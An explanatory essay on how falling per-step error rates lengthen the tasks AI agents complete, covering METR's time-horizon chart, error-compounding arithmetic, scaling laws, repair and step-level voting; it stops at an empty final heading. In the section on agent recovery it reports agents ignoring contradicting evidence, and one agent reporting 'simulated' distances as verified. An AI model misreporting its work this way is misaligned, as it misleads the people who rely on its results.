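# How falling error rates lengthen the tasks AI agents can complete, and whether the returns accelerate

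## The claim that small reliability gains bring large returns

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. A mistake in any action can spoil the whole task, so the length of the tasks an agent can complete depends heavily on how often it errs. Some researchers, investors and forecasters conclude from this that steady technical progress in AI brings accelerating practical returns.

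If any mistake ends a task, and the chance of a mistake is the same at every step whatever happened before, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 300-step task about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it about 74% of the time. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the task length at which an agent has an even chance of finishing rises from 69 steps for the first to 693 for the second.

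The wider claim built on this arithmetic is that steadily improving models make fewer errors per step, fewer errors let them complete longer tasks, and longer tasks are worth more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make most of this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A familiar worry is that each increase in computing power improves a model's raw prediction of text by less than the one before. They respond that marginal gains in single-step accuracy can compound, allowing models to complete much longer tasks. They also observe that employers often pay people for their time, so an agent's economic value may follow the length of the tasks it can complete.

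They are right to make that last link conditional. A manager who can divide a week-long project into one-hour tasks already gets part of the project's value from an agent that can complete only one-hour tasks. An agent that can complete longer tasks saves her from dividing the project, checking the pieces and joining them, which may be most of the effort in one line of work and very little in another.

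### Terms

A step is a unit of work at which the agent can go wrong, and its size is a modelling choice. Sinha and colleagues use a small step in their experiments, which is to look up a number and add it to a running total. Someone studying chatbots might instead count each token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at one go. The error rate depends on this choice. Grouping the first agent's 300 steps into 30 larger ones raises its error rate per step from 1% to almost 10%, but its chance of finishing stays at 5%. A per-step error rate (ε) therefore means little without a definition of the step.

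Task length can be measured by counting steps, but most real work isn't divided into marked steps. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a researcher at METR, the nonprofit behind the best-known measurements, says the number of actions a task requires is one intuition for what he wants to capture, but a "mushy" one. METR instead measures how long a person with the relevant skills needs to complete the task. In Rein's examples, picking out which of a few files probably holds a password takes seconds. Writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal representations of words takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

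An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may take much more or less time. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the longest horizon achieved by any agent to double.

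An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer uses ten times the reference model's compute, with methods that need only a third as much calculation for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold, or about 1.5 OOMs.

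### METR and its chart

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has about 30 staff and an office in Berkeley, California. It began in 2023, when its staff split off from another AI safety nonprofit to provide independent evaluations of leading models, according to a New York Times profile that The Indian Express republished in 2026. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it computing credits but no cash.

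METR first published its chart in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It had timed skilled people on a range of software and reasoning tasks and run AI models on the same tasks. The time people took predicted the models' success well. Then-current models almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people over about 4 hours. METR then plotted each model's 50% horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months over six years.

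This became the main evidence in the debate for several reasons. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty, so models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it, and comparisons across many years have to switch between tests. As Rein explains, measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a 2019 model that can pick out a file name and a 2025 agent that does hours of engineering on the same axis. Anybody can also understand the unit. Because the line is steep, forecasts from it tolerate crude measurement. METR calculated that if its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted date for a given ability would move by only about two years. The chart also fitted an explanation close to the arithmetic of the two agents, since METR observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

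Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), thinks we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about futures with very capable AI, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. He reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to such AI. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) partly tests the complaint about the sample, though not the one about the tasks, by rerunning the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times carried through. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated growth rate therefore looks more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.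 However, the doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the public data do not let us test.

METR has had to update its task set as models improve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, separates the original Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0) from Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which uses the same method with more tasks. A further set, TH2, dates from November 2026. METR's capability update of that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is becoming more difficult. Strong models solve so many of the hardest tasks that estimates at the upper end are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence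 interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### Three claims that sound like one

People who argue that falling error rates bring accelerating returns often treat three claims as one. The claims need different evidence, and only the last is about accelerating returns to compute.

The first claim is that task length rises faster than accuracy, which follows arithmetically from the assumptions about mistakes. In the opening example, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point and task length rose tenfold. But the error rate also fell tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, so task length rose only in proportion to the drop in errors. Whether the improvement was "small" therefore depends on whether it is measured by accuracy or by error rate, though preventing nine out of every ten remaining errors is probably not a small engineering task.

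The exponential growth of task length over time is a separate, empirical claim. Sinha and colleagues show how it is compatible with benchmark scores that seem to level off. If a model starts with 50% accuracy on a single step, its accuracy must rise to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98% for task length to double each time. These gains get smaller, so progress seems to slow when only accuracy is measured. But each doubling requires the error rate to fall by roughly half, and the formula does not imply that this will happen at a steady pace.

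Measuring growth over time also leaves out its cost, since developers multiplied their spending on compute over the same years. The third claim is therefore that task length grows by a *rising factor* for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by 4, taking it from 1 hour to 4, 16 and 64. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the horizon doubles every six months, which is fast exponential growth with constant returns to compute. If developers then speed up so that effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, the doubling time drops to about four months and the line on the chart bends upwards, but each tenfold increase still multiplies the horizon by 4. Returns to compute accelerate only if that factor itself rises, say from 4 to 6 to 10.

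Returns accelerate when each further equal step of input brings a larger gain than the last, so the answer depends on the scales used to measure input and gain. With the constant factor of 4, the first tenfold increase in compute adds 3 hours to the horizon and the second adds 12, which looks like acceleration. The two gains are equal when measured as factors, because each increase multiplies the horizon by 4. The time added per unit of compute shrinks, from 20 minutes for each extra unit between 1 and 10 to 8 minutes between 10 and 100. The third claim measures input in tenfold steps and gain in factors.

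Faster growth in time horizons is therefore weak evidence for the third claim. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the TH1.1 results, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. But it forecasts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, makes up a sizable share of compute spending. On that reading, much of the speed-up comes from reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly while it was still a small share of that spending.

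Evidence from the AI company Anthropic seems to point the other way, but it is inconclusive. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and credited most of the acceleration to help from AI. That means more progress for each unit of raw compute. But better algorithms count towards *effective* compute, so if AI assistants mainly sped up the search for better algorithms, the return per order of magnitude of effective compute may not have changed. The scores also come from an index of general capability, and task length could have followed a different trend. Outsiders cannot easily investigate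 further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, as they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### LeCun's argument from diverging errors

Yann LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher, used the multiplication of error rates to argue against language models before anyone used it to argue for investing in them. He objected to their autoregressive design, in which they produce text one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before. In seminar slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he let *e* be the probability that a token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. In tweets preserved on the Japanese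 notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), he conceded that training can make *e* smaller but denied that it can remove the problem. He thought the solution would be models that are not autoregressive.

From this, Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct text falls to half after about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and after about 700 at 0.1%. These are the same numbers as for the two agents, but here they are presented as bad news. The essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a sympathetic summary by a commenter, Razied, who says that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, yet it "merely doubles" the length of coherent text.

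Sinha and colleagues adopt similar assumptions, citing LeCun, but use the equation to argue that more reliable steps make longer tasks possible. The two camps agree on the mathematics but disagree about how fast error rates fall, which no formula can settle. Razied treats halving the error rate as a rare achievement, whereas under the same formula METR's trend would require a halving about every seven months.

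Both readings also make the same three simplifying assumptions, which Miranda lists: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. One reply to Razied disputes the third assumption. Models that reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text goes on. If this is common, LeCun's conclusion does not follow. The optimistic formula would also be less reliable, because an agent that gets better at correcting its mistakes can complete longer tasks without making fewer of them.

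### The judgements involved

To get from a falling error rate to accelerating returns, a reader has to decide the following, roughly in this order.

1. What counts as a step, and what error rate per step a task of a given length demands.
2. How much the agent can check, retry and repair, since a mistake that it corrects does not end the task.
3. Whether errors compound at a constant rate in controlled experiments, or become more frequent as a task goes on.
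4. Whether human completion time is a fair substitute for the number of steps. A task can take a person long because it has many parts, or because one part is hard.
5. What success rate to ask for. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), objects that a graph which demands only 50% success does not address reliability at all.
6. Whether long tasks fail because they offer more occasions for an independent slip (the step-counting model) or because their hardest subtask is beyond the agent (the weakest-link model). If the second is right, fewer slips on easy steps will lengthen tasks very little.
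7. Whether the doubling time has really shortened, given how noisy the recent measurements are.
8. How much training compute the growth consumed, which decides the third claim.
9. What a run of the agent costs. If it costs more than the person would, a longer horizon may bring no return.
10. Whether horizons on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents' success on the company's own research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such internal data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what agents manage in practice.
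11. How far ahead to extend the line. METR's original forecast, that agents would handle a wide range of week-long tasks after two to four more years, holds only if the trend does.

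## Computing task length from the per-step error rate

Suppose an agent goes wrong at any step with probability ε, whatever happened before. It gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, and *n* steps right in a row with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. To find the task length it completes with success rate *s*, set that probability equal to *s* and take logarithms:

(1 − ε)^*n* = *s*

*n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln *s* / ε

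The approximation holds because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. It overstates the length by about 5% when ε is 10%, and by only 0.5% when ε is 1%. The exact formula gives these lengths, in steps:

| Error rate per step (ε) | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

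The last value in the first row is below one because an agent that fails one step in ten cannot complete even one step with 99% reliability.

Halving ε doubles the length at every success rate. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 138, the 80% length from 22 to about 45, and the 99% length from one step to two. This happens because *s* appears only in the numerator and ε only in the denominator. For the same reason, the ratios between the lengths are nearly the same in every row, with the 50% length about 3 times the 80% length and 69 times the 99% length. A manager who wants 99% success instead of 50% must assign tasks one sixty-ninth as long or wait for an error rate 69 times lower.

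Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same formula to minutes of human working time instead of steps. He assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. An agent's 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. So an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work just as reliably by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of succeeding at both Monday's and Tuesday's.

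METR's data match one of the formula's predictions but not another. If falling error rates lengthen tasks by the same factor at every success rate, the 50% and 80% horizons should double at the same pace. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports doubling times of 207 and 204 days. But it finds 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while the formula predicts about three times.

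A gap that wide would appear if agents became less likely to fail the further they got into a task. Statisticians often describe such cases with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*b*)^κ). Here *b* sets the typical length, and the hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. A gap of four to six times corresponds to a κ between about 0.8 and 0.6. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates by Hamilton of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, and quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that hazard rates probably aren't constant after all. However, it argues that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the hazard rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant hazard rate, produces the same shape.

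The same improvement lengthens the horizon by different amounts under the two explanations. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, halving all the rates still doubles every horizon. If the hazard rate really falls during a task, with κ at 0.7, halving it at every point multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. In both cases, each further halving multiplies the horizon by the same factor again.

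### Why the curve explodes when plotted against accuracy

The length of task an agent can complete rises slowly with single-step accuracy at first, then steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. When task length is measured at a 50% success rate, improving accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step. Improving it from 98% to 99% adds 35 steps, and from 99% to 99.9% another 624. Sinha and colleagues calculate that task length increases with accuracy, *p*, at a rate of roughly ln 2 / (1 − *p*)², which is a hundred times higher at 99% than at 90%.

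Much of the curve's apparent steepness comes from plotting accuracy in percentage points. A gain of one point removes a tenth of the remaining errors at 90% accuracy, but all of them at 99%. If equal distances along the horizontal axis instead corresponded to removing equal shares of the remaining errors, each would multiply task length by the same factor. The formula contains no threshold, although Sinha and colleagues write of one and point to "sharp growth" in length once accuracy passes 80%. The point where the line seems to take off depends on the range of the vertical axis. It is near 90% when the axis stops at 50 steps and near 99.9% when it runs to 5,000.

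A test whose tasks are all the same length can also make steady progress look sudden. On 100-step tasks, an agent with an error rate of 10% succeeds about 0.003% of the time. At an error rate of 1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.1%, 90% of the time. The test score would therefore stay near zero, rise sharply, and then level off, even if the error rate fell by the same factor every year.

Researchers have debated such leaps under the name of emergent abilities, skills that smaller models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly show. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that many of these leaps come from the choice of metric. A score that requires an exactly correct answer can jump while the probability the model gives to each token improves smoothly. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) offers a possible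 example. Across 19 models, scores on its multi-step benchmark stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^25 calculations, then rose abruptly. The last step in one group of problems is simple division, which nobody would expect to require a new ability, so the paper suggests that errors accumulating across the steps produced the jump. That explanation is plausible for this one benchmark, though a new ability at an earlier step could also have contributed.

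### How flattening scores can hide growing length

Sinha and colleagues derive the shrinking accuracy gains from the same length formula, ln *s* / ln *p* rounded up to a whole step, where *s* is the target success rate and *p* is the step accuracy. If the length completed with 50% success doubles every period, the step accuracy needed after *t* periods is 2^(−1/2^*t*), which rises by less each period. They call the calculation illustrative because step accuracy did not stay constant in their experiments.

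The effect is very large at high accuracy. Raising single-step accuracy from 99.93% to 99.97% doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete, from 1,024 steps to 2,048. Models with these two accuracies would be hard to distinguish on a test of 1,000 single steps, because each would make fewer than one mistake on average.

This is a sound warning against reading a plateau as the end of progress, but it doesn't show that progress continues behind every plateau, because scores flatten in much the same way when progress slows. Suppose one developer releases four models with accuracies of 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, and another releases four with accuracies of 90%, 95%, 97% and 98%. The final scores differ by less than a percentage point. But the first developer has halved the error rate each time and reached a 50% length of 55 steps, while the second has cut it by half, then by 40%, then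 by a third, and reached only 34 steps. Telling the two cases apart requires plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale, with enough test questions to measure it.

### What happens when errors fall with compute

To say anything about returns, the formula needs a second relationship, between the error rate and what the developer spends. Researchers often find that a model's errors fall as a power of training compute, *C*:

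ε = *a* × *C*^(−α)

Here *a* is the error rate at a reference level of compute, where *C* is 1, and α sets how fast errors fall from there. Substituting this into the length formula gives:

*n* ≈ (−ln *s* / *a*) × *C*^α

Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies task length by 10^α, whether the developer goes from 1 unit to 10 or from 100 to 1,000. The next table shows task lengths at 50% success for two values of α, with a starting error rate of 1%.

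| Compute | ε if α = 0.3 | Length in steps | ε if α = 0.7 | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 | 1% | 69 |
| 10 | 0.50% | 138 | 0.20% | 347 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 276 | 0.040% | 1,741 |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 550 | 0.0079% | 8,726 |

Ten times the compute doubles task length when α is 0.3 and multiplies it by five when α is 0.7. At 0.7, doubling task length takes only 2.7 times the compute. Returns don't accelerate in either case, because each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by the same factor. Task length would grow faster than compute only if α were above 1, and even then that factor would stay constant.

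For task length to grow by a larger factor with each tenfold increase in compute, each increase would have to remove a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before. For example, if task length is to grow by factors of 4, 6 and 10 over three successive increases, an error rate that starts at 1% would have to fall to 0.25%, then 0.042%, then 0.0042%, which means removing 75%, 83% and 90% of the remaining errors. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and these error rates would bend below it. That bend would have to come from the way models learn, because the compounding of errors over a task cannot produce it.

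Practitioners' experience doesn't obviously suggest such a bend. VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that "Every single nine is the same amount of work", meaning the nines in 90%, 99% and 99.9% reliability. Each extra nine of per-step reliability multiplies task length by about ten, so if this holds for single steps, equal amounts of work multiply task length by the same factor.

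### Whether a power law is a fair assumption

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, provide some evidence for the power law. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. For a fixed ratio of training text to model size, they found that accuracy *Q* follows −ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α, where *A* and α differ between benchmarks. If each benchmark question counts as one step, −ln *Q* equals the −ln(1 − ε) in the length formula. The number of questions a model could answer correctly in a row would then grow exactly in proportion to *C*^α.

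When fitted to smaller training runs, the law predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points. A more flexible law, which allowed the trend in accuracy to bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points. This mildly supports a constant exponent, but the test covered less than a tenfold increase in compute, and the trend could still bend with more compute.

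An error of two percentage points in predicted accuracy also produces a large error in task length. If the law predicts 95% accuracy, a true figure of 93% gives a 50% length of about 10 steps, while 97% gives about 23. A fit that predicts benchmark scores very well can therefore predict task length poorly, and the problem gets worse as accuracy approaches 100%. Krajewski and colleagues studied only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They warn that later training can change the relationship and that the exponents may depend on the training method. Developers now put much of their effort into that later training, so these exponents can't be assumed to hold for agents.

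Under the power law, errors also keep falling towards zero as compute grows. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) derives a similar law with an extra constant, γ, for the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. Task length then has a ceiling of −ln *s* / γ. If γ is 0.001, no agent can exceed 693 steps at 50% success, however much its developer spends. Adding that constant to the case with α at 0.7 gives lengths of 63, 231, 496 and 642 steps at successive orders of magnitude of compute, so the factor by which length grows shrinks from 3.7 to 2.1 to 1.3. Krajewski and colleagues leave this constant out of their main law but add a ceiling on accuracy in an alternative version, because some benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions. Wrong labels affect only the test, but ambiguous instructions from a client might limit a real agent in this way.

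### Lewis's objection that capability has no scale

So far, the meaning of "accelerating" has depended on whether one counts steps or factors. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is a more basic problem. Measuring whether AI capability is speeding up requires an interval scale, on which an extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as an extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of heating. Benchmark scores don't provide one. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at the subject than one who gets 4, but she isn't 50% better. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticises people who search benchmark curves for speed-ups and inflection points.

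Lewis accepts that the time horizon is a stronger candidate because it has a real zero and real multiples, but he finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of raw score on METR's tasks. The same results therefore rise roughly steadily when plotted as scores and exponentially when plotted as horizons, and we can't tell from the data which curve shows capability.

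Treating the horizon itself as capability also has odd consequences. Lewis gives the 50% horizon as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The advance between these two versions would then be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. He concedes that the estimates are very uncertain at this length, and that on the 80% horizon the advance is only 40% as large as everything before it. But the same result follows for any quantity that more than doubles between two releases.

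Lewis's explanation is that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the task's difficulty relative to that person's ability. Someone who has memorised the multiplication tables can answer in a second what takes a child a minute, and a doctoral student can solve in an hour a problem that would take that first person weeks of study. Few people would use these differences in time to measure how much better one person is at mathematics than another. If he is right, steady gains in AI ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon, and that growth would reflect how human task times increase with difficulty as much as how AI improves.

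Measuring task length in human time answers part of this objection. It lets us test, without any scale of capability, whether each tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by a larger factor than the last. Lewis also accepts that which people are timed probably matters little for the general shape of the curve. This holds if slower workers are slower by the same ratio on every task.

The answer fails if the ratio of slower workers' times to skilled workers' times changes with task length. Suppose slower workers take twice as long as skilled ones on a ten-minute task but five times as long on an eight-hour task. An agent that progresses from the first task to the second has lengthened its horizon 48-fold measured by skilled workers' times and 120-fold measured by slower workers' times. An apparent acceleration could then come entirely from who was timed on the longer tasks.

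Measuring tasks in human time also doesn't show which gains matter. One commenter on Lewis's essay argues that temperature has the same problem, since a one-degree change is much harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature, and that scientists cope by choosing measures that predict the outcomes they need. Lewis similarly recommends arguing about specific questions in their own units, and he considers money the least bad general measure. Doublings are the useful unit for a forecaster who wants to know when agents will complete month-long tasks, because counting them gives the date. An employer who pays by the hour may care more about the number of hours gained.

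## Allowing for checking, retries and recovery

In the length formula, every mistake ends the task, but agents can often correct their mistakes. If an agent mistypes a file name, the command returns an error message, and the agent can read it and try again. The mistake then adds a step or two to the task.

Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a rate of ε per step, and catches and repairs a share *c* of them before they do harm. Only the remaining mistakes end the task, so the effective error rate is ε(1 − *c*), and task length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). For an agent that errs at 1% of steps:

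| Share of mistakes repaired (*c*) | Effective error rate | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

The last agent can complete tasks a hundred times as long as the first, although both make mistakes equally often.

Better repair could also make returns accelerate. Task length grows by factors of 2, 5 and 10 from one row to the next, so returns would accelerate if each tenfold increase in compute moved an agent down one row. But repair need not improve in that pattern. If each tenfold increase halved both the mistakes and the share that went unrepaired, task length would quadruple every time. Growth would be faster than if only the mistakes halved, but returns would be constant.

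Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent in the last row wrongly changes one in a thousand of its correct steps, its effective error rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and its 50% length falls from 6,931 steps to about 640. The risk is greatest when the agent has only its own judgement to check against. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside information. It also points out that the logic for retrying and recovering belongs to the harness, the software that runs the model's loop and tools. A developer can therefore raise *c* without training a better model.

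### Three rates instead of one

An agent may carry a mistake for many steps before repairing it or failing because of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r*, fails permanently with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated.

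They choose illustrative values of 3% for *q* and 5% for *b*. If the agent never repairs anything, it has about an 11% chance of surviving 100 steps, and more than half of the surviving runs still contain an error. If *r* is 25%, the chance of survival rises to about 64%, and most of the surviving runs are clean.

Every contamination eventually ends in repair or failure, and the chance of failure is *b*/(*b* + *r*). The run therefore fails at a rate of roughly *q* × *b*/(*b* + *r*) per step, which is the earlier formula with *c* equal to *r*/(*b* + *r*). With *r* at 25%, one in six contaminations ends in failure, compared with all of them when there is no repair.

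Wang and colleagues conclude that survival on long runs depends mainly on the repair rate. This is true in their example because unrepaired mistakes take 20 steps on average to become fatal, so even a small chance of repair at each step has time to work. If *b* were 50% instead of 5%, the same *r* of 25% would save only a third of contaminated runs. Preventing mistakes still matters. Halving *q* without any repair raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from 11% to 31%, the same gain as raising *r* from zero to 5% without changing *q*.

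### How often agents recover

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, and its effects became visible much later, so the agents had time to notice it. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

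In 34 runs, the agent responded to a problem, usually by making a new plan or retrying, but it never fully removed the error. Typically, it changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so it fell back into the same loop.

These figures do not show how often agents repair their mistakes, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which the agents repaired every mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out. Even in this sample, in most of the 11 runs where a human annotator had blamed an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did, the agents had repaired that earlier mistake before another one caused the run to fail. An AI model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often human annotators would agree with it.

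Several other studies they cite come closer to measuring repair. With SWE-agent, an early coding system, GPT-4's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. If *c* were 57% for all mistakes, tasks could be about 2.3 times as long as without repair. In CUA-Recovery, a 2026 benchmark that places agents on a computer desktop where something has already gone wrong, the agents recognised the error at most 44% of the time. When another researcher inserted faults into the output of agents' tools, the agents reported 91% of the explicit errors but only 59% of the wrong values that looked plausible. Repair rates from programming, where many mistakes produce error messages, may therefore be too high for work in which wrong figures look plausible.

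Retrying can also do damage. UndoBench, another benchmark they cite, tested what happens when an agent takes an action but never receives confirmation. Simply retrying duplicated the action's effects in 53% of trials, which would be a serious problem if the action were a payment.

### Voting on each step

A developer can also reduce errors without relying on the agent to notice them, by asking the model for the same step several times and counting the answers as votes. One rule is to keep asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently correct with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is:

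1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer *k* votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds of a correct decision.

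With an accuracy of 99% and a required lead of three votes, those odds are 99³ to 1, and the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The 50% length rises from 69 steps to about 670,000. Most steps need only three votes, so the agent makes about three times as many model calls per step.

The result depends heavily on the model's accuracy. At 90%, the same lead leaves an error rate of one in 730. At 50%, voting has no effect. At 40%, it raises the error rate from 60% to 77%, so voting can't fix steps that the model usually gets wrong.

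Voting makes task length more sensitive to improvements in the model. With a lead of three, the error rate after voting is roughly proportional to the cube of the model's error rate, so halving the model's errors multiplies task length by eight instead of two. In the power-law example with α at 0.3, each tenfold increase in training compute would also multiply task length by eight instead of two, but the factor would still be the same for every increase.

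At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote multiplies task length by 99. Doubling the lead from one to two therefore multiplies length by 99, and doubling it again to four multiplies length by a further 9,801. Returns accelerate relative to the number of calls per step. But a longer task also has more steps, each needing more calls, so the total number of calls grows slightly faster than task length.

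### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-level voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models usually solved it with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero as disks were added. The paper used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

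The MAKER system uses a separate model call for every vote on every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the system passes the winning answer to the next step. No call includes the rest of the history, so confusion at one step can't spread through a growing transcript. This matters because models may make more errors when their earlier mistakes are in the prompt.

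MAKER requires a lead of three votes. Short answers were wrong about one time in a thousand, so a lead of two would leave about one wrong move in the whole task, while a lead of three would leave about one wrong move in a thousand such tasks. MAKER also discards answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since about 10% of long answers were wrong. With these settings, it solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

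The run took more than three million calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't use extended reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues chose it after measuring several models' error rates and projecting what the full run would cost with each. They estimate that it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. A more expensive reasoning model would have raised the total cost even if it had never made a mistake. The team projected an even lower cost for an open model, gpt-oss-20B, but found the service that ran it less dependable.

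This is good evidence that a fixed error rate need not limit the length of a task whose steps are simple and known. However, Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a computer program can solve the puzzle and that they gave the model the strategy. Cognizant, whose lab ran the experiment, describes the achievement in its article *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution of a known plan".

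### Why open-ended work is harder

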